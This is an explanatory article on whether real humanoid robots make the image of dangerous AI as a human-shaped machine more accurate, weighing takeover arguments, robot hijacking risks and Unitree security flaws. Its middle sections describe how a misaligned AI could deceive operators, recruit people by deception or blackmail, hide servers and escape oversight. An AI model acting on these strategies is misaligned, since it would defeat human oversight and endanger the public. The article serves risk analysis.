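# Do real humanoid robots make the robot image of AI danger more accurate?

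## What the robot image says about AI

The robot image is the habit in fiction, news and stock art of showing dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) as a human-shaped machine. AI researchers have long called it misleading because the systems that worried them were programs in data centres, which could do great damage without a body. That objection was easy to accept while human-shaped robots were mostly laboratory projects. Between 2024 and 2026, companies began to sell them in the tens of thousands, many of them controlled by large AI models related to the ones behind chatbots. Do these robots make the image more accurate?

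Shipments of humanoid robots have grown quickly. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts them at about 2,500 in 2024; Fortune (2026) gives more than 13,000 for 2025; and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives more than 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026. Comparisons with the Terminator have returned too. When *Terminator 2* came back to French cinemas after 35 years, the magazine of France's national research centre asked two roboticists, "Was Terminator II right?" (*Terminator II avait-il raison ?*, CNRS Le journal). *AI poised at threshold of 'Terminator' moment* (Bhattacharya, 2026), an Indian news agency story, opens with a viral clip of a dancing robot that hits a boy in the face.

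### The picture

A typical robot image shows a metal figure with red eyes and a weapon. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute complains that journalists adorn articles with "evil-looking metal monsters with red shiny eyes". A milder version accompanies AI stories of every kind. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots* describes it as a shiny, usually white, humanoid robot in some clichéd scene. The background is very often blue. Better Images of AI's *A Guide for Users and Creators* (2023) lists other common elements, including a glowing brain and Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot hand. Image generators also produce humanoid robots. In the test behind AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, over 90% of one generator's pictures of AI contained humanoids. Even the white robot, which is not frightening in itself, can leave viewers thinking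 that AI has a face and two arms.

Real machines now roughly fit the outline of the robot image. A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually a head and two legs, and its makers design it to work in places built for people, with stairs, door handles and shelves at human height. It is one kind of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine of any shape. Driverless taxis, drones that steer themselves and warehouse arms that decide how to grip a parcel are also embodied AI.

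### Three claims in one picture

The robot image runs together three claims:

- The form claim: advanced AI comes in human-shaped bodies.
- The pathway claim: AI harms people by means of those bodies.
- The appearance claim: people can recognise dangerous AI by looking at it.

Each can be true while the other two are false, as some invented cases make clear.

In a hypothetical city, humanoid robots with the best available AI greet shoppers, dance in theme parks and never hurt anyone, while a program on a rented server empties people's bank accounts. The form claim is true there. The pathway claim is false because the harm took a software pathway, a route through computers and networks, such as hacking, fraud or persuasion, with no robot involved. The appearance claim is also false, since nobody can see fraud by looking at a server. The robots' jobs in this example are not far from those in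 the present market. DIGITIMES names shops, theme parks and public places as the main source of growth in shipments, while Counterpoint Research (2026) gives manufacturing a share of only 13% and warehousing and logistics 5% for the first half of the year.

The pathway claim can be true even when the form and appearance claims are false. Suppose that nearly all advanced AI stays in data centres and works through screens, but one care home owns a dozen humanoids. An AI breaks into their control system and uses them to injure residents. The pathway claim holds because human-shaped bodies did the harm. The form claim fails as a general description of advanced AI because those twelve machines are a rare exception. The appearance claim fails because the robots looked the same as they had before the break-in. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer,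 Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry about robots in this position, where an attacker is "one software update or hack away" from directing them.

The appearance claim can also be true on its own. If the only AI that ever killed anyone controlled gun turrets and armed drones with visible barrels, people could tell dangerous AI from the rest by sight, even if no humanoid robots existed.

In less tidy conditions, the appearance claim is doubtful because a robot's looks leave out two important facts. The first is who controls it. Ubergizmo's *That Terminator Fight Looks Real, But Autonomy Is The Real Question* (2026) discusses a viral clip of a man facing a tall humanoid and points out that a real-looking encounter does not prove that the robot fights on its own. A person may be moving its arms remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation, and the same robot can operate autonomously at another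 time.

The other fact is what the AI is trying to achieve. Much of the worry among researchers concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Such a system need not be conscious or hate anyone. The Future of Life Institute compares it to people building a hydroelectric dam on the site of an anthill. The builders are competent and have nothing against ants, but the ants are in the way. The institute also gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose behavior is goal-directed, which is all that matters to the person it is chasing. Because red eyes signify malice, they would be a poor warning of misaligned AI even if a manufacturer fitted them to a real robot.

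### What "more apt" can mean

People who argue over whether the robot image has become more apt are often answering different questions.

The question may be whether the image is accurate about AI now. If so, the answer depends on the story beside the picture. In 2022 a Google employee said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and Chubb and Çetin recall that many outlets illustrated the news with the Terminator. LaMDA produced text and had no body. Chubb and Çetin objected that such pictures "can suggest the presence of robots where there are none". That objection doesn't apply to a picture of a humanoid beside a 2026 report on humanoids in warehouses, but it still applies to the same picture beside a report on chatbots or hiring software.

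They may instead be asking whether the image is accurate as a forecast. A forecast needs a date, since a prediction that something will happen "one day" can never be proved wrong, and it must be clear which of the three claims it concerns. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, expects robots in daily life within five to ten years; three years earlier Tan would have said "Probably not in my lifetime". That forecast is about how common capable robots will be, not about harm, and it bears on the form claim only if the robots turn out to be humanoid. A Ukrainian official quoted by Andersen (2026), in *AI-chefer slog alarm om menneskeheden*, expects remote-controlled humanoids at the front in about five years and probably AI-controlled ones in about ten. This forecast concerns the pathway claim, but it is partly a statement of intent, because the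 official is an anonymous weapons developer whose own side is working towards that result.

Or they may be asking whether the image is a useful illustration, one that helps people understand the danger. A picture can get an idea across even if every detail is false. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, defends the Terminator comparison on these grounds. In skluug's account, the case for concern is that people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and that this AI may not share their goals. The films contain both ideas. Skynet, the military computer network that starts the war, attacks people because they threaten it and try to switch it off, not because it hates them. skluug argues that when people ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator*, they mean machines wiping out humanity, and few are asking about plot details such as time travel.

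This is a fair defence of the plot, but it does less for the robot image, because skluug's argument rests on Skynet, which is a network. The human-shaped assassin belongs to the part of the film that skluug concedes is unrealistic. The image can also distract from other uses of AI. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, in a summary titled *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (CISAC), warns that imagining war fought by Terminators may hide the duller uses that will matter sooner, such as data analysis and decision support.

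Robot sales change what is true now, at least for stories about robots, and they are some evidence about the future. They have little bearing on whether a robot is a good illustration of AI danger. Seeing real robots in the street might even make it a worse one, by giving people something definite to watch while the danger comes from elsewhere.

### Why one true claim does not carry the others

A story that comes true in one respect tends to gain credit as a whole. The arithmetic does not support this. Take some invented numbers, chosen only to show how the parts combine. Let the form claim have a probability of 0.9. Let the pathway claim have a probability of 0.2 if the form claim is true, and let the appearance claim have a probability of 0.3 if both of the others are true. The chance that the whole robot image is right is the product:

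0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054

That is about one in twenty, although the form claim by itself is close to certain. The rest of the probability falls as follows.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Form claim false | 1 − 0.9 | 0.100 |
| Form claim true, pathway claim false | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.720 |
| Form and pathway claims true, appearance claim false | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| All three true | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.054 |

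On these numbers the likeliest world by far is one with plenty of humanoid robots in which AI does its harm by other means.

Now suppose that the same person, a few years ago, had given the form claim only 0.3. The probability of the whole image was then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.018. When the robots arrived, the form claim rose to 0.9 and the probability of the whole tripled to 0.054. But even if the form claim became certain, the product would rise only to 0.06. Going higher would require evidence for the other two claims, and a sales figure is poor evidence for either. We can't tell from it how well the robot works, how easily an outsider could take it over, or whether an AI with a harmful goal would have an easier way to reach it.

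The form and pathway claims are linked in one way, which is that more humanoid robots create more opportunities for harm. In the example, the chance that both claims are true rises from 0.06 to 0.18 as the robots arrive. That increase comes entirely from the number of robots. The chance that AI does harm through humanoid bodies once they are common stays at 0.2.

### Where the main views part

Most of the disagreement is about that 0.2.

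Some people think dangerous AI needs no body, but "merely an internet connection", as the Future of Life Institute puts it. They think it can get people to do physical tasks by paying, persuading or deceiving them. People who hold this view can fully accept the form claim without changing their minds. Flemming Splidsboel, a researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies whom Andersen interviewed about armed humanoids, has the related worry that armies will bring AI into their decisions and a simple situation will then escalate far too quickly.

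Others argue that bodies add danger even if AI doesn't need them. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) calls the human intermediary a bottleneck. People hesitate, get bored and go home, but a robot under an AI's direct control would not. Vermeer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about national security, and insist that one need not "invoke science fiction tropes" to do so. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, a 2025 position paper, divides the risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones. A home robot with cameras, for example, poses an informational risk without touching anyone. These arguments are compatible with the view that AI needs no body, since an AI that can do harm without a body might still do more with one.

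Some people think the robots are still too limited to matter much. In spring 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. But it ran on a pre-mapped track, in its own lane, with a support crew following behind, as Barez (2026) notes in *AI robots can go rogue*. Robert Playter, then head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told an audience in January that "The hard stuff is useful work", according to Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026). Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day even if it acted as intended 99% of the time. Clumsy robots can still cause accidents, though, and the robots may not stay this limited. The Physical AI Safety Institute concedes that today's AI could more easily get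 people to act than control a robot, and disputes only how long that will last.

A last group accepts that machines matter but doesn't think they need a human shape. Boero (2026), in *Terminator 2 a 35 ans et ressort au cinéma*, sums up the French roboticists' view that robots stumble while drones are changing war. Rachman and colleagues expect much of the physical AI of the near future to take less human forms. The RAND paper, despite its alarm, fits here too. In its worst case, robots, driverless vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by carrying explosives to fuel tanks, while other vehicles block the roads and locomotives block the railway. Vermeer and colleagues consider a robot a systemic danger when it combines mobility, skilled handling of objects and enough onboard computing power to run advanced AI. A good humanoid would have all of these, but so would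 a machine on wheels with two capable arms.

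## The case that dangerous AI needs no body

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, makes the usual objection to the robot image by criticizing the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". Articles like this suggest that machines will rise up because they have become conscious or evil. The institute identifies three misconceptions in them, about consciousness, evil and robots. A machine can do harm without being conscious or malicious. A driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The institute also thinks a misaligned superhuman AI would need only an internet connection, not a robot body, to beat the financial markets, out-invent scientists, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that nobody else understands. Even if robots were physically impossible, it could pay people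 to work for it or trick them into doing so.

Real humanoid robots bear only on the last of these points. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Greater intelligence brings control, even over things that are stronger.
2. An AI can gain money, access to computers and influence over people online.
3. It can then pay, persuade or deceive people into doing physical tasks.
4. Therefore it can do enormous harm without a body.

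### Intelligence and control

For the first step, the institute points to tigers, which people control by being smarter, not stronger. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) makes the same comparison with lions and then considers an objection. Human civilisation is a danger to lions, but they would kill a lone human who had nothing to make tools from, and a lone AI might be just as helpless. Alexander answers that the AI would have all of human society and technology to manipulate.

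Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), an interview with Jon Bateman for the Carnegie Endowment, Soares argued that such an AI would not need anyone to arm it. He said that people often locate the danger in giving AIs robot bodies and guns, or control of nuclear weapons, but that our ancestors were "naked in the savanna" and humans went on to make their own nuclear weapons. A machine with that kind of ability could do the same, working much faster than people do.

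These examples show that intelligence beats strength, but not that it can do without hands, because the people who caged the tigers and built the bombs had hands. Bateman added that early humans had no cleverer species watching them, ready to switch them off. Soares agreed that this difference gives people more of a chance. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus's review of the book, makes the general objection that "intelligence is not the same as power". So the argument depends mostly on the second and third steps, which explain how an AI without hands would get the use of human ones.

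### Money, servers and hired hands

The easiest part of the case to believe is that an AI could get money. Alexander's example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown person who posted a design for Bitcoin on a cryptography forum, kept some of the currency and became a multibillionaire. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more recent example, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells. Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, asked for funds to hire a server, and donations from its audience left it holding more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, treats this as proof that an AI can make money, though he calls the value nominal. The episode proves that people will give money to an AI that asks openly, but not that an AI could keep and spend such a sum against its operators' wishes.

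Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* covers the later steps in more detail. Karnofsky assumes that AIs want to defeat humanity and asks only whether they could. He notes that renting a server doesn't generally require anyone to turn up in person. AIs might also find security holes in the systems they run on, and appear to be working for their owners while using the machines for something else. For physical tasks, they would recruit people through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. Those people could acquire property to house servers, factories and research, creating what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". The authorities might find it very hard to detect because it would officially belong to humans.

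According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar progression. The AI first pays or blackmails individuals. It then breaks into the systems that run critical infrastructure, which gives it leverage over many more people. It takes control of complex machinery and robots last.

### A planet of remote workers

Karnofsky explains how AIs could be dangerous without bodies by comparing them to an imagined population of highly skilled humans on another planet. This population is about as large as ours, is growing fast, and is trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that people would be right to worry about these humans, so they should also worry about a similar number of AIs.

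The numbers come from the gap between the cost of developing an AI and the cost of running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then pay for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work

That is equivalent to about 300 million copies working for a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

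These are illustrative figures for an AI built around 2036, and the result is sensitive to them. If training took only 10^28 operations and each copy needed the same computing power to run, the first batch would be 3 million copies. The comparison also assumes that the population is united. Three hundred million remote workers with one purpose would be a threat to civilisation, but they would be closer to a labour market if they had different employers and conflicting instructions. Kraus similarly argues that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead.

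### Unnecessary but useful

The people who make the argument mostly accept that an AI could do more with robots than without them. Karnofsky's list of what AIs could do without bodies includes operating robots and military equipment remotely. He also expects businesses to put AIs in charge of many robots because it will be profitable, and imagines AIs getting unwitting people to manufacture robots with back doors. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the website for their book, that an AI could not confine its interests to computers, because computers are physical infrastructure. They point out that humans evolved with no particular interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but dug giant mines there because they wanted metal.

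The disagreement is partly about timing. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay about how AI might speed up the physical economy, expects people working under AI direction to come before fully autonomous robot factories, because that stage requires only better thinking. Demand for robots then grows as human labour reaches its limits. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same order. An AI that wanted to do without people would have to become what Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI, with robots to operate its factories and mines. The Future of Life Institute's remark about a world without robots therefore holds for an AI that causes a catastrophe, but not for one that has to keep its electricity running afterwards.

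Some people think a body matters earlier, during training. A commenter on the forum LessWrong reads the essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* as arguing that a language model trained on internet text won't become a powerful agent, while an AI trained in a robot body might. The commenter replies that people can train AIs in robot bodies. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the essay's argument makes AI safe, but in giving it the commenter gives up the claim that bodies are unnecessary. If the essay were right, the spread of humanoid robots would be an important warning sign.

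### How capable the AI has to be

The institute's claim is persuasive largely because it is about superhuman intelligence. Kelsey Piper accepts this part of the case in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. Piper compares people trying to contain a superintelligence to small children trying to fool a parent, unaware that the superglue on the floor and on their hands gives them away. But Piper guesses that the leading labs will produce systems that are superintelligent in some respects and far from a general superintelligence, and the comparison applies much less to those. Kraus similarly suggests that AI that is only moderately superhuman might struggle to invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in the book's fictional takeover.

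Karnofsky designed the planet comparison to meet the objection that the argument needs a godlike machine, since the comparison requires only human-level skill in very large numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself almost at once, think faster and work without breaks. Neither reply covers a single AI with human-level skill in some areas and serious gaps in others. That system would still be dangerous without a body, because it could commit fraud or break into a hospital's computers as a criminal with a laptop could, but it could not overthrow anyone.

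It is hard to judge where current AI falls between these cases. In October 2025, Soares said in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* that AIs that tried to escape in laboratory tests were not close to succeeding. AI capabilities have advanced a lot since then, but skill at technical work is poor evidence that an AI could recruit accomplices or hide a server farm.

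### Whether people would notice

Relying on people looks like a weakness for an AI, because people can become suspicious and refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person an AI recruits has a 1% chance of discovering the plan and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is about 90% with ten recruits, about 37% with 100, and under 1% with 500. A plan that needs a large workforce is therefore hard to keep secret, even if almost everyone is easy to fool.

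Kraus lists other points where people could intervene. Cheap language models could read a more powerful AI's memory, outputs and emails for signs of scheming, AI companies could guard their systems better, and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Kraus also finds it implausible that nobody in the book's story suspects an autonomous AI, even during a plague that lasts for years. Bateman asked Soares why an escaped AI would be any harder to deal with than a terrorist group or a cartel, which governments can monitor and attack.

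People who hold this view reply that there may be little for a recruit to notice. The institute imagines people doing an AI's bidding "unwittingly", and someone whose job is to rent a building has no obvious reason to refuse. The invented 1% figure might therefore be far lower for most tasks. Karnofsky accepts that there would probably be warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of winning. Soares told Bateman that people might recover from some early losses of control, but not from losing control of an AI above a certain level of ability. On Clearer Thinking, he added that a real superintelligence would not reveal the problem until it was too late to solve.

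Another reply is that people might notice and do nothing useful. Mowshowitz concedes that the story needs people to miss what is happening, or at least fail to coordinate against it, and calls this one of its "hard steps", but expects that plenty of people would suspect something without changing the outcome much. The book's precedent is leaded petrol, which stayed in use for a long time despite clear warnings because nobody had definitive proof. That is a fair comparison for a profitable product that does slow damage, but less so for an attack. Soares gives a better example. About ten years earlier, people used to assure Soares's institute that nobody would let a powerful AI onto the internet and that only trained gatekeepers would talk to it, but companies then put their AIs online as soon as they could.

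Together, these replies are persuasive about a superintelligence but much less so about a weaker AI. An AI that makes mistakes has to go undetected by every person it hires, and it can't count on all of them being careless.

### What humanoid robots would change

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for safe physical AI, write that digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands". They see this as a limit that physical AI removes. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the same description without seeing much of a limit, because an AI would have several billion people to act through.

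On their view, humanoid robots would mainly make things more convenient for a dangerous AI. It would need to pay and deceive fewer people, and fewer people might go to the police. It could also replace hired people with its own machines sooner. Karnofsky thinks AIs will probably come to operate large numbers of cars, robots and military drones, but says the situation would be risky even if they didn't. Without humanoid robots, a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would still be nearly as dangerous.

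## The case that robot bodies add to the danger

Some researchers think a dangerous AI would depend on people, who could refuse to help or call the police. They consider this dependence an important protection and expect capable robots to weaken it.

### The person in the middle

The Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit launched in 2026, is concerned with robot foundation models. A robot foundation model is a single large AI model, trained on broad data, that turns camera images and plain-language instructions such as "unload the truck" into robot movements. The institute argues that a chatbot with a harmful goal must persuade someone to carry out the physical steps, as Google's Gemini allegedly tried to do in a case now before the courts. An AI with a capable robot could carry out every step itself.

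The earlier invented example, in which each recruit has a 1% chance of reporting the AI's plan, shows how much this could matter. With 500 recruits, the chance that nobody reports it is under 1%. If robots do 400 of the 500 jobs, that chance rises to about 37%, and if they do 490, to about 90%. The plan would be more likely to go unreported because the AI would have fewer people to deceive, even if it got no better at deceiving them.

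Robots would bring some risk of discovery too, because their owners might notice that one was missing and because robots need charging and repair. But a robot wouldn't have second thoughts and go to the police, as a human accomplice might.

The institute concedes that people are still easier for AI to use than robots, so its argument depends on a forecast. By its count, companies had raised more than $18.7 billion for robot AI by mid-2026. Investors are betting that robots in use will collect the data needed to train better ones, and that this data will do for movement what internet text did for language. The amount invested doesn't show that they are right, and the institute says only that the bet "may be correct".

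The institute also thinks robots could become skilled with their hands before digital AI can advance robotics research on its own. The order matters because if digital AI could do this first, the safety of robots would depend largely on whether that AI was safe, and the people who worry about programs in data centres would have been right to focus on them.

Alt and colleagues at Convergent Robotics, their new laboratory, answer a stronger version of this objection, that a superintelligent language model will simply solve robotics. They reply that physical work takes many different skills, which they expect AI to acquire gradually, through training and use in real places. That would give people time to choose what kind of robots they want. Their argument is a good reason to study robot safety now, but it doesn't show that the first very dangerous AI will have a body.

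### What a body changes

The companies behind the leading chatbots run them on their own servers, where they can refuse requests and cut off users. A robot about to drop a glass can't wait for an answer from a distant server, so makers have strong reasons to put the computing on board. The institute expects this to make robots harder to secure. Someone who has the robot may be able to break into the model or retrain it to remove its restrictions.

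People may also trust a machine more readily if it has an expressive, human-like body. The institute worries that people will become emotionally dependent on such robots, and adds that a misaligned AI that still needed human help might get it more easily. This is one of the few arguments in the white paper that depend on the robot's human shape. Most of the others would apply equally to a box on wheels. For example, a home robot of any shape carries a camera and microphone around the house and stores the floor plan and the household's schedule.

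A more speculative argument is that bodies could make AI cleverer. Some cognitive scientists think that people learn efficiently because they can move around and handle things, and the institute considers it plausible that AI would gain general intelligence in the same way. Alt and colleagues would count it as evidence against this idea if a model trained purely on text developed strong physical skills and a good understanding of the physical world, and they would then be less inclined to think that robot AI needs its own safety methods.

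Alt and colleagues also worry that physical actions are often irreversible. Stopping a robot can be harder than stopping a chatbot, which its maker can withdraw by changing the software on a server. To shut down a fleet of robots, people may have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent connection would let the maker stop them remotely, but it would also give attackers a way in.

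Safeguards designed for chatbots may not help much with robots. The institute cites a test in which Anthropic's language model Claude steered a robot and, when a user asked, photographed confidential material with the robot's camera. Claude refuses to reveal such material in text. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, likewise warn that people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions, and call for several layers of protection that account for the robot's surroundings. Vijay Kumar, one of the team, criticises today's guardrails as "designed for pixels, not physics" in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*.

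Existing robot standards have a different gap. They are meant to prevent collisions, but, as Alt and colleagues point out, a robot could hand a knife to a toddler without colliding with anyone. According to the post *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety*, work on robot safety "guards the wrong layer", because it stops the robot from bumping into people but leaves the model's decisions unchecked. The post rejects both the doom scenario and the idea that robots are just chatbots with motors.

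Each ability that engineers add to a robot also gives attackers something new to target. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, illustrates this with a series of machines. An attacker can only fool the camera of a door that recognises faces, but can also interfere with the reasoning of a talking robot museum guide, and with a driverless car's choice of route. A humanoid can do physical damage with its hands. A future robot with a long-term memory could keep behaving dangerously after an attacker corrupted that memory once. The survey is good evidence that advanced robots have many weak points, but it can't show how often anyone will exploit them, because it covers attacks that researchers devised and tested, mostly in laboratories and simulations.

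### Harm without injury

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, divides the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and lists twelve more specific risks. Most of the cases it uses to illustrate them are still imaginary.

| Type of risk | Specific risks | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate harm; accidents | A humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table |
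| Informational | Loss of privacy; misinformation | A robot spreads its developer's propaganda while folding laundry |
| Economic | Lost jobs; inequality; concentrated power | A rich businesswoman buys a fleet of humanoids, while poorer people have to rent |
| Social | Bias; unclear liability; lack of trust; unhealthy attachment; upheaval in society | A robot surgeon removes a healthy organ, and nobody knows whom to blame |

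Only the physical risks strictly require a machine that can move. A chatbot can spread propaganda or attract unhealthy devotion, and Perlo and colleagues accept that many of the risks extend those from software. But they argue that a body makes these risks worse. For example, a biased program might wrongly refuse someone a loan, while a biased robot on peacekeeping duty could injure an innocent passer-by.

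Perlo and colleagues also compared the twelve risks with laws and standards in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Rules for industrial robots, driverless cars and data protection already cover parts of the physical and informational risks, but the researchers found a serious lack of rules for all three economic risks, emotional attachment and social upheaval. Unlike the other risks, the economic ones could arise from robots that work too well. A robot that never drops a glass or misunderstands an instruction is safer for the people around it, but it is also a better replacement for a worker or a soldier.

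### One owner, many robots

Large groups of people have some power over those who employ or command them because they can stop cooperating. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Perlo and colleagues expect employers who own robots to depend less on workers and become less responsive to workers' needs, while customers come to depend on the owners for goods and services. They think this concentration of power might eventually help someone carry out a coup.

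Alt and colleagues explain why a few companies might own most of the robots. Software is cheap to copy, but a robot fleet requires factories, suppliers and repair workshops, which favour very large businesses. These companies could take most of the profits, leaving people with insecure jobs doing whatever the robots can't yet do. The change would also be hard to reverse. Once a warehouse or port is rebuilt around machines, people can no longer easily work there, and they gradually forget how to do the work. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities where planners are struggling to undo decades of building for cars.

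The political argument is simpler. A coup normally needs the support of thousands of soldiers, any of whom might refuse. Alt and colleagues argue that if machines did most of an army's work, a coup could need the agreement of only a few people at the top. The Physical AI Safety Institute also warns that anyone who controlled many capable robots would be very hard to remove.

Perfectly obedient robots could pose this danger without misaligned AI or hackers, because they would follow a dictator's orders. The dictator would need a great many robots that can do a soldier's or police officer's job. These robots wouldn't need to be humanoid, since drones and armed vehicles could replace many soldiers. A human shape would help mainly with entering buildings, searching rooms and detaining people.

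### One flaw, many robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer and colleagues worry more about attackers who don't own the robots. Their paper concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They imagine an attacker, possibly a government or a rogue AGI, finding one weakness that many robots share and using it to take control of them all. An AGI would make this easier because it could help break into the robots and then direct thousands of them at once without thousands of human operators.

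A weakness shared by many robots is more dangerous than a different weakness in each. Suppose a city has 1,000 robots. If each robot has a different weakness, and a hacker has a separate 1% chance of finding each one, the hacker will probably control about ten robots and has practically no chance of controlling 100. If all the robots have the same weakness, and the hacker has a 1% chance of finding it, the hacker will usually control none but has a 1% chance of controlling all 1,000. The average is ten robots in both cases, but only the shared weakness could lead to a catastrophe.

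Vermeer and colleagues set out what different attackers might do with hijacked robots, from intimidation to catastrophic damage:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |
| Organised group | Stalking its opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
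| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

All the attackers in this table are human. Elsewhere, Vermeer and colleagues mention a misaligned AGI as another possible attacker, but they are mainly concerned with people who use AI and robots against other people. An individual, for example, could use somebody else's robot to commit an assault with less risk of injury or arrest. The paper suggests that AI agents might even offer to hijack robots for a fee.

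The robots in the paper include cars, delivery vehicles and drones, which do most of the damage in many of the scenarios. But Vermeer and colleagues have a particular reason to worry about humanoids, which they consider the clearest example of a general-purpose robot. Someone who hijacks a robot gains whatever abilities it has, so a hijacked humanoid could in principle do most of what a person in the same room could, while a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner could do very little. A humanoid that is good only at dancing would be of little use to a hijacker, because the danger comes from the range of things a robot can do.

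### Flaws in robots already on sale

Security researchers have shown that outsiders can take over commercial humanoids. Most of the public findings concern Unitree, a Chinese company whose robots are easier to study because they are relatively cheap and easy to buy.

The first warning involved a robot dog. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that an older Unitree model contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called it a "direct national security threat" and thought the backdoor was intentional. Unitree replied that the flaw did not affect its newer models, including its humanoids, which had a more secure system.

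Within six months, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had disclosed a different flaw that did affect the humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), a nearby attacker could gain complete control of two humanoid models and two robot dog models. An infected robot could then find and take over others within wireless range without human help. Makris said that an attacker might end up with "an army of robots". The researchers' published demonstration only made a robot restart.

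Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May 2025. They said the company stopped replying in July, and they went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris wondered whether the company was adding such flaws deliberately or was careless, and thought both equally bad. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company, had separately found Unitree robots sending data to servers in China without notifying their users.

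Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, took full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid in 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that after about three months of work, he could take over the robot from nearby without touching it. An attacker could then spy through its camera and microphone, change how it moves, or turn off the system that keeps the roughly 90-pound (41-kilogram) robot from colliding with people. Once again, one robot could pass the attack on to another, although Laflamme had only two robots in a single room to test this on.

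Unitree was more cooperative this time. It fixed the part of the problem on its own servers within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. Laflamme described working with the company as close to ideal. The flaws in the robots are harder to repair. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that it was unclear which versions of the robot's software, if any, contained the fixes.

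These findings make Vermeer and colleagues' scenario more believable, because several models shared a flaw, the access was complete, and the attack could spread between machines. The attack would spread far less widely than in the scenario, however, because each infected robot has to be close to the next. It could spread among 50 humanoids in a warehouse, but not from a robot in a laboratory to one across the city. An attacker who controlled a manufacturer's update system would not need the robots to be close together, since a single update could reach every robot of that type.

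Human researchers found the flaws without AGI, and Paganini stresses that Laflamme used familiar techniques. Unitree's problems may be typical. IEEE Spectrum expects researchers to find similar flaws in other companies' robots and notes that robot makers say little about security in public.

### Remedies and their cost

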